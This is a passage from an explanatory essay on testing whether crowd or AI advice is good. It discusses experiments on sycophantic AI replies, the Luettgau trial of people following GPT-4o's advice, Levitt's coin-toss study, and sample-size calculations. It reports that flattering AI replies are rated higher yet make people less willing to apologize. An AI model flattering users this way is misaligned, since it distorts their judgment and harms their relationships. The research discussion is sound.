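|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labeled as human or AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
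| Participant's own conflict | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, but after reading them were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict, by 28, 21 and 10 percent in the three experiments. They also trusted the flattering source more and were more willing to return to it. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of those who had read flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read critical ones.

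An AI system wrote all the replies, but in the second experiment the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants rated the supposedly human replies higher, yet flattery affected their judgment of the conflict about equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written the replies. A flattering comment on a forum could therefore harm a reader's judgment to a similar degree.

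Being less willing to apologize is a bad result only if an apology was due. For the imagined conflicts, the experiment relied on the forum's crowd vote to establish that the asker was at fault. For the participants' own conflicts, no outside judge had decided who was at fault. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took attempts at neutrality as approval, so they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

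Even so, the results are a good reason not to test advice by how people rate it immediately. If the forum was right about the imagined conflicts, participants gave higher ratings to the replies that misjudged those conflicts. If voters and askers both like flattery, a developer who checked forum votes against askers' first reactions could mistake their agreement for evidence that the votes were right.

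### Whether people follow the advice

A developer could check after a few weeks whether the asker followed the advice. This might seem a more serious test, since acting on advice takes more effort than rating it.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,302 people in Britain, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the company Limbic AI. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the model about hobbies and interests. About 95 percent of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

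Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the control group, where the advice was mostly about hobbies. But their well-being was no better than the control group's. They scored slightly lower on a combined measure of mood, health and life satisfaction right after the conversation, and by the second survey the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

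Participants who followed the advice did report more improvement in well-being than those who ignored it, but the same pattern appeared among people who had talked about hobbies. Without this comparison group, the advice would have looked effective. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely to follow advice and to feel better later. The same could be true of forum members who take the advice they are given and report good results.

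People also didn't seem more careful when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between whether participants followed the advice and how consequential, irreversible or time-consuming it was. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to follow advice from conversations where the model had flattered them more. Judging advice by whether people follow it can therefore reward some of the same qualities as an immediate rating.

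The trial tested one conversation with one model, and participants reported their own behavior. Two or three weeks is too short to judge a career move, and a general measure of well-being could miss a small benefit in one part of life. Because the control group also talked to the model, the trial can't show whether a conversation was better than no conversation. It didn't test crowds, so advice from a forum might have done better or worse. It does show that advice can change what people say they do without making them measurably better off. If the woman left her job, that would therefore not be evidence that the 61 members who recommended it were right.

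### Letting a coin decide

Even if the woman leaves and is happy six months later, she might have been just as happy if she had stayed. Comparing her with people who stayed doesn't solve this, because people who leave differ from people who stay in many ways. The economist Steven Levitt got around this problem by asking undecided people to toss a coin.

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website Levitt set up in 2013 for people struggling with a decision. They chose a question, answered a survey and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant keeping things as they were. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on "Should I quit my job". Levitt surveyed people again after two and six months.

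Many people ignored the coin, especially on important decisions. There, heads raised the share of people who made a change by only about 11 percentage points. But chance alone determined who got heads, so the two groups should have been alike on average before the toss. Levitt could therefore estimate the effect of a change on the people whose decision the coin had swayed:

$$\text{effect of a change}=\frac{\text{average happiness after heads}-\text{average happiness after tails}}{\text{share who changed after heads}-\text{share who changed after tails}}$$

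For important decisions, the estimated gain on a ten-point happiness scale was 0.6 points after two months, which was not statistically significant, and 2.2 points after six months, with a standard error of 0.65. For less important decisions, such as going on a diet or dyeing one's hair, there was no clear effect.

The estimated benefit of quitting a job was 5.2 points of happiness after six months, which is very large and probably too high. The coin changed the share of people who quit by only 7 percentage points, so the estimate comes from dividing a happiness difference of about 0.36 points by 0.07. With a standard error of 2.3, only an estimate of about 4.5 points or more could have been statistically significant. If the true benefit was 1 or 2 points, any significant benefit found in a study of this size would be a large overestimate.

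The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited many of them through his *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All were having trouble deciding and were willing to consult a coin. Many dropped out, and the study ended before others were due for their second survey. Levitt received 13,935 surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply, and he estimates this could account for 25 to 30 percent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions after six months.

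Happiness and behavior were mostly self-reported, but about 30 percent of participants named a friend or relative whom Levitt could also survey. On important decisions, participants and the people they named agreed roughly 90 percent of the time about whether the participant had made the change. People who made a change were happier by about the same amount whether Levitt used their own ratings or the other person's. This suggests that participants reported honestly, but there were too few pairs to check the estimated effect of the coin.

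The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. That assumption could fail if some people felt guilty about disobeying the coin, or relieved that they no longer had to choose.

Despite these problems, the study is evidence that some personal choices have measurable consequences. If the right answer is the one that would make the woman happier, researchers can at least partly test whether a vote on her job is wrong. But the coin flips give an average for undecided people like those in the study, not an answer for her in particular. If leaving makes most such people happier, a forum that told everyone to leave would usually be right, even if nobody read the posts.

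### How to test a crowd

The easiest questions to test are those with an outcome that anyone can check later. For example, the woman might ask whether her manager will approve a transfer by June. A developer could test a forum on questions like this in five steps:

1. Fix the target before anyone votes. For a transfer, it could be written approval by June 30. For a question about well-being, the developer has to choose the exact survey question and date. In Levitt's two-month survey, people's happiness had a correlation of only 0.18 with their belief that they had made the correct decision, so the two could give very different results.
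2. Sample questions at random from the kind the forum will have to answer. Kumar and colleagues drew theirs from a forum's most popular posts, which may attract better replies than ordinary ones.
3. Collect the votes privately, before anyone knows the outcome. Keeping each person's vote separate also makes it possible to check how a smaller panel would have done.
4. Follow up every asker, including those who ignored the vote, and ask what happened before asking what they think of the advice. Levitt asked people whether they would make the same decision again with perfect foresight, scoring yes as 1 and no as 0. On important decisions, the average was 0.89 after two months. If askers tend to approve of whatever they did, almost any advice they followed will look good.
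5. Compare the forum with the base rate, which is how often someone would be right by always giving the most common answer.

The choice of baseline can change how useful the forum's predictions look. Suppose the developer follows 800 requests for a transfer, and managers refuse 600 of them. Someone who always predicted refusal would be right 75 percent of the time. The forum predicts approval in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them, which gives it 620 right answers overall, or 77.5 percent. That is only 20 more than anyone could get by predicting refusal every time without reading the posts, so comparing the forum with a coin toss would exaggerate what its votes add.

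The test also needs a lot of questions. Suppose the two outcomes are equally common, so the base rate is *p*₀ = 0.5, and the forum's true accuracy is *p*₁. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none, the developer needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

questions, assuming that the forum's errors on different questions are independent.

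| Forum's true accuracy | Questions needed to distinguish it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

More voters can't make up for too few questions. If a thousand people vote on each of 50 questions, the developer still has only 50 verdicts to check. If half the askers never report back, the developer has to start with about 1,560 to end up with 780, and the result may still be misleading if those who reply had better outcomes than the rest.

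Whether the woman should leave is harder to test, because nobody can observe both of her possible futures. A developer could combine a private vote with Levitt's method. Undecided askers would post their questions, the forum would vote without showing them the result, and each asker would then toss a coin to decide whether to leave. If the votes contain useful information, leaving should help askers more when the forum voted for leaving than when it voted for staying. If leaving helps both groups equally, the votes contain no information about who should leave, even if most of them were right.

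This experiment would need a very large sample for a decision as serious as quitting a job. Suppose leaving raises happiness by half a standard deviation, and the coin changes the decision of 7 percent of askers, as it did for job quitting in Levitt's study. The average difference between heads and tails would be only 0.035 standard deviations. Detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 26,000 askers in each of the forum's two groups, and comparing the groups could take more.

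Smaller decisions would be much easier to study. On Levitt's less important questions, the coin toss still shifted the share of people who had made the change by about 30 percentage points after six months. If the change brought the same benefit, about 1,400 askers per group would be enough to detect it. A developer could start with these decisions, but a forum that gives good advice about joining a gym may still give bad advice about leaving a job.
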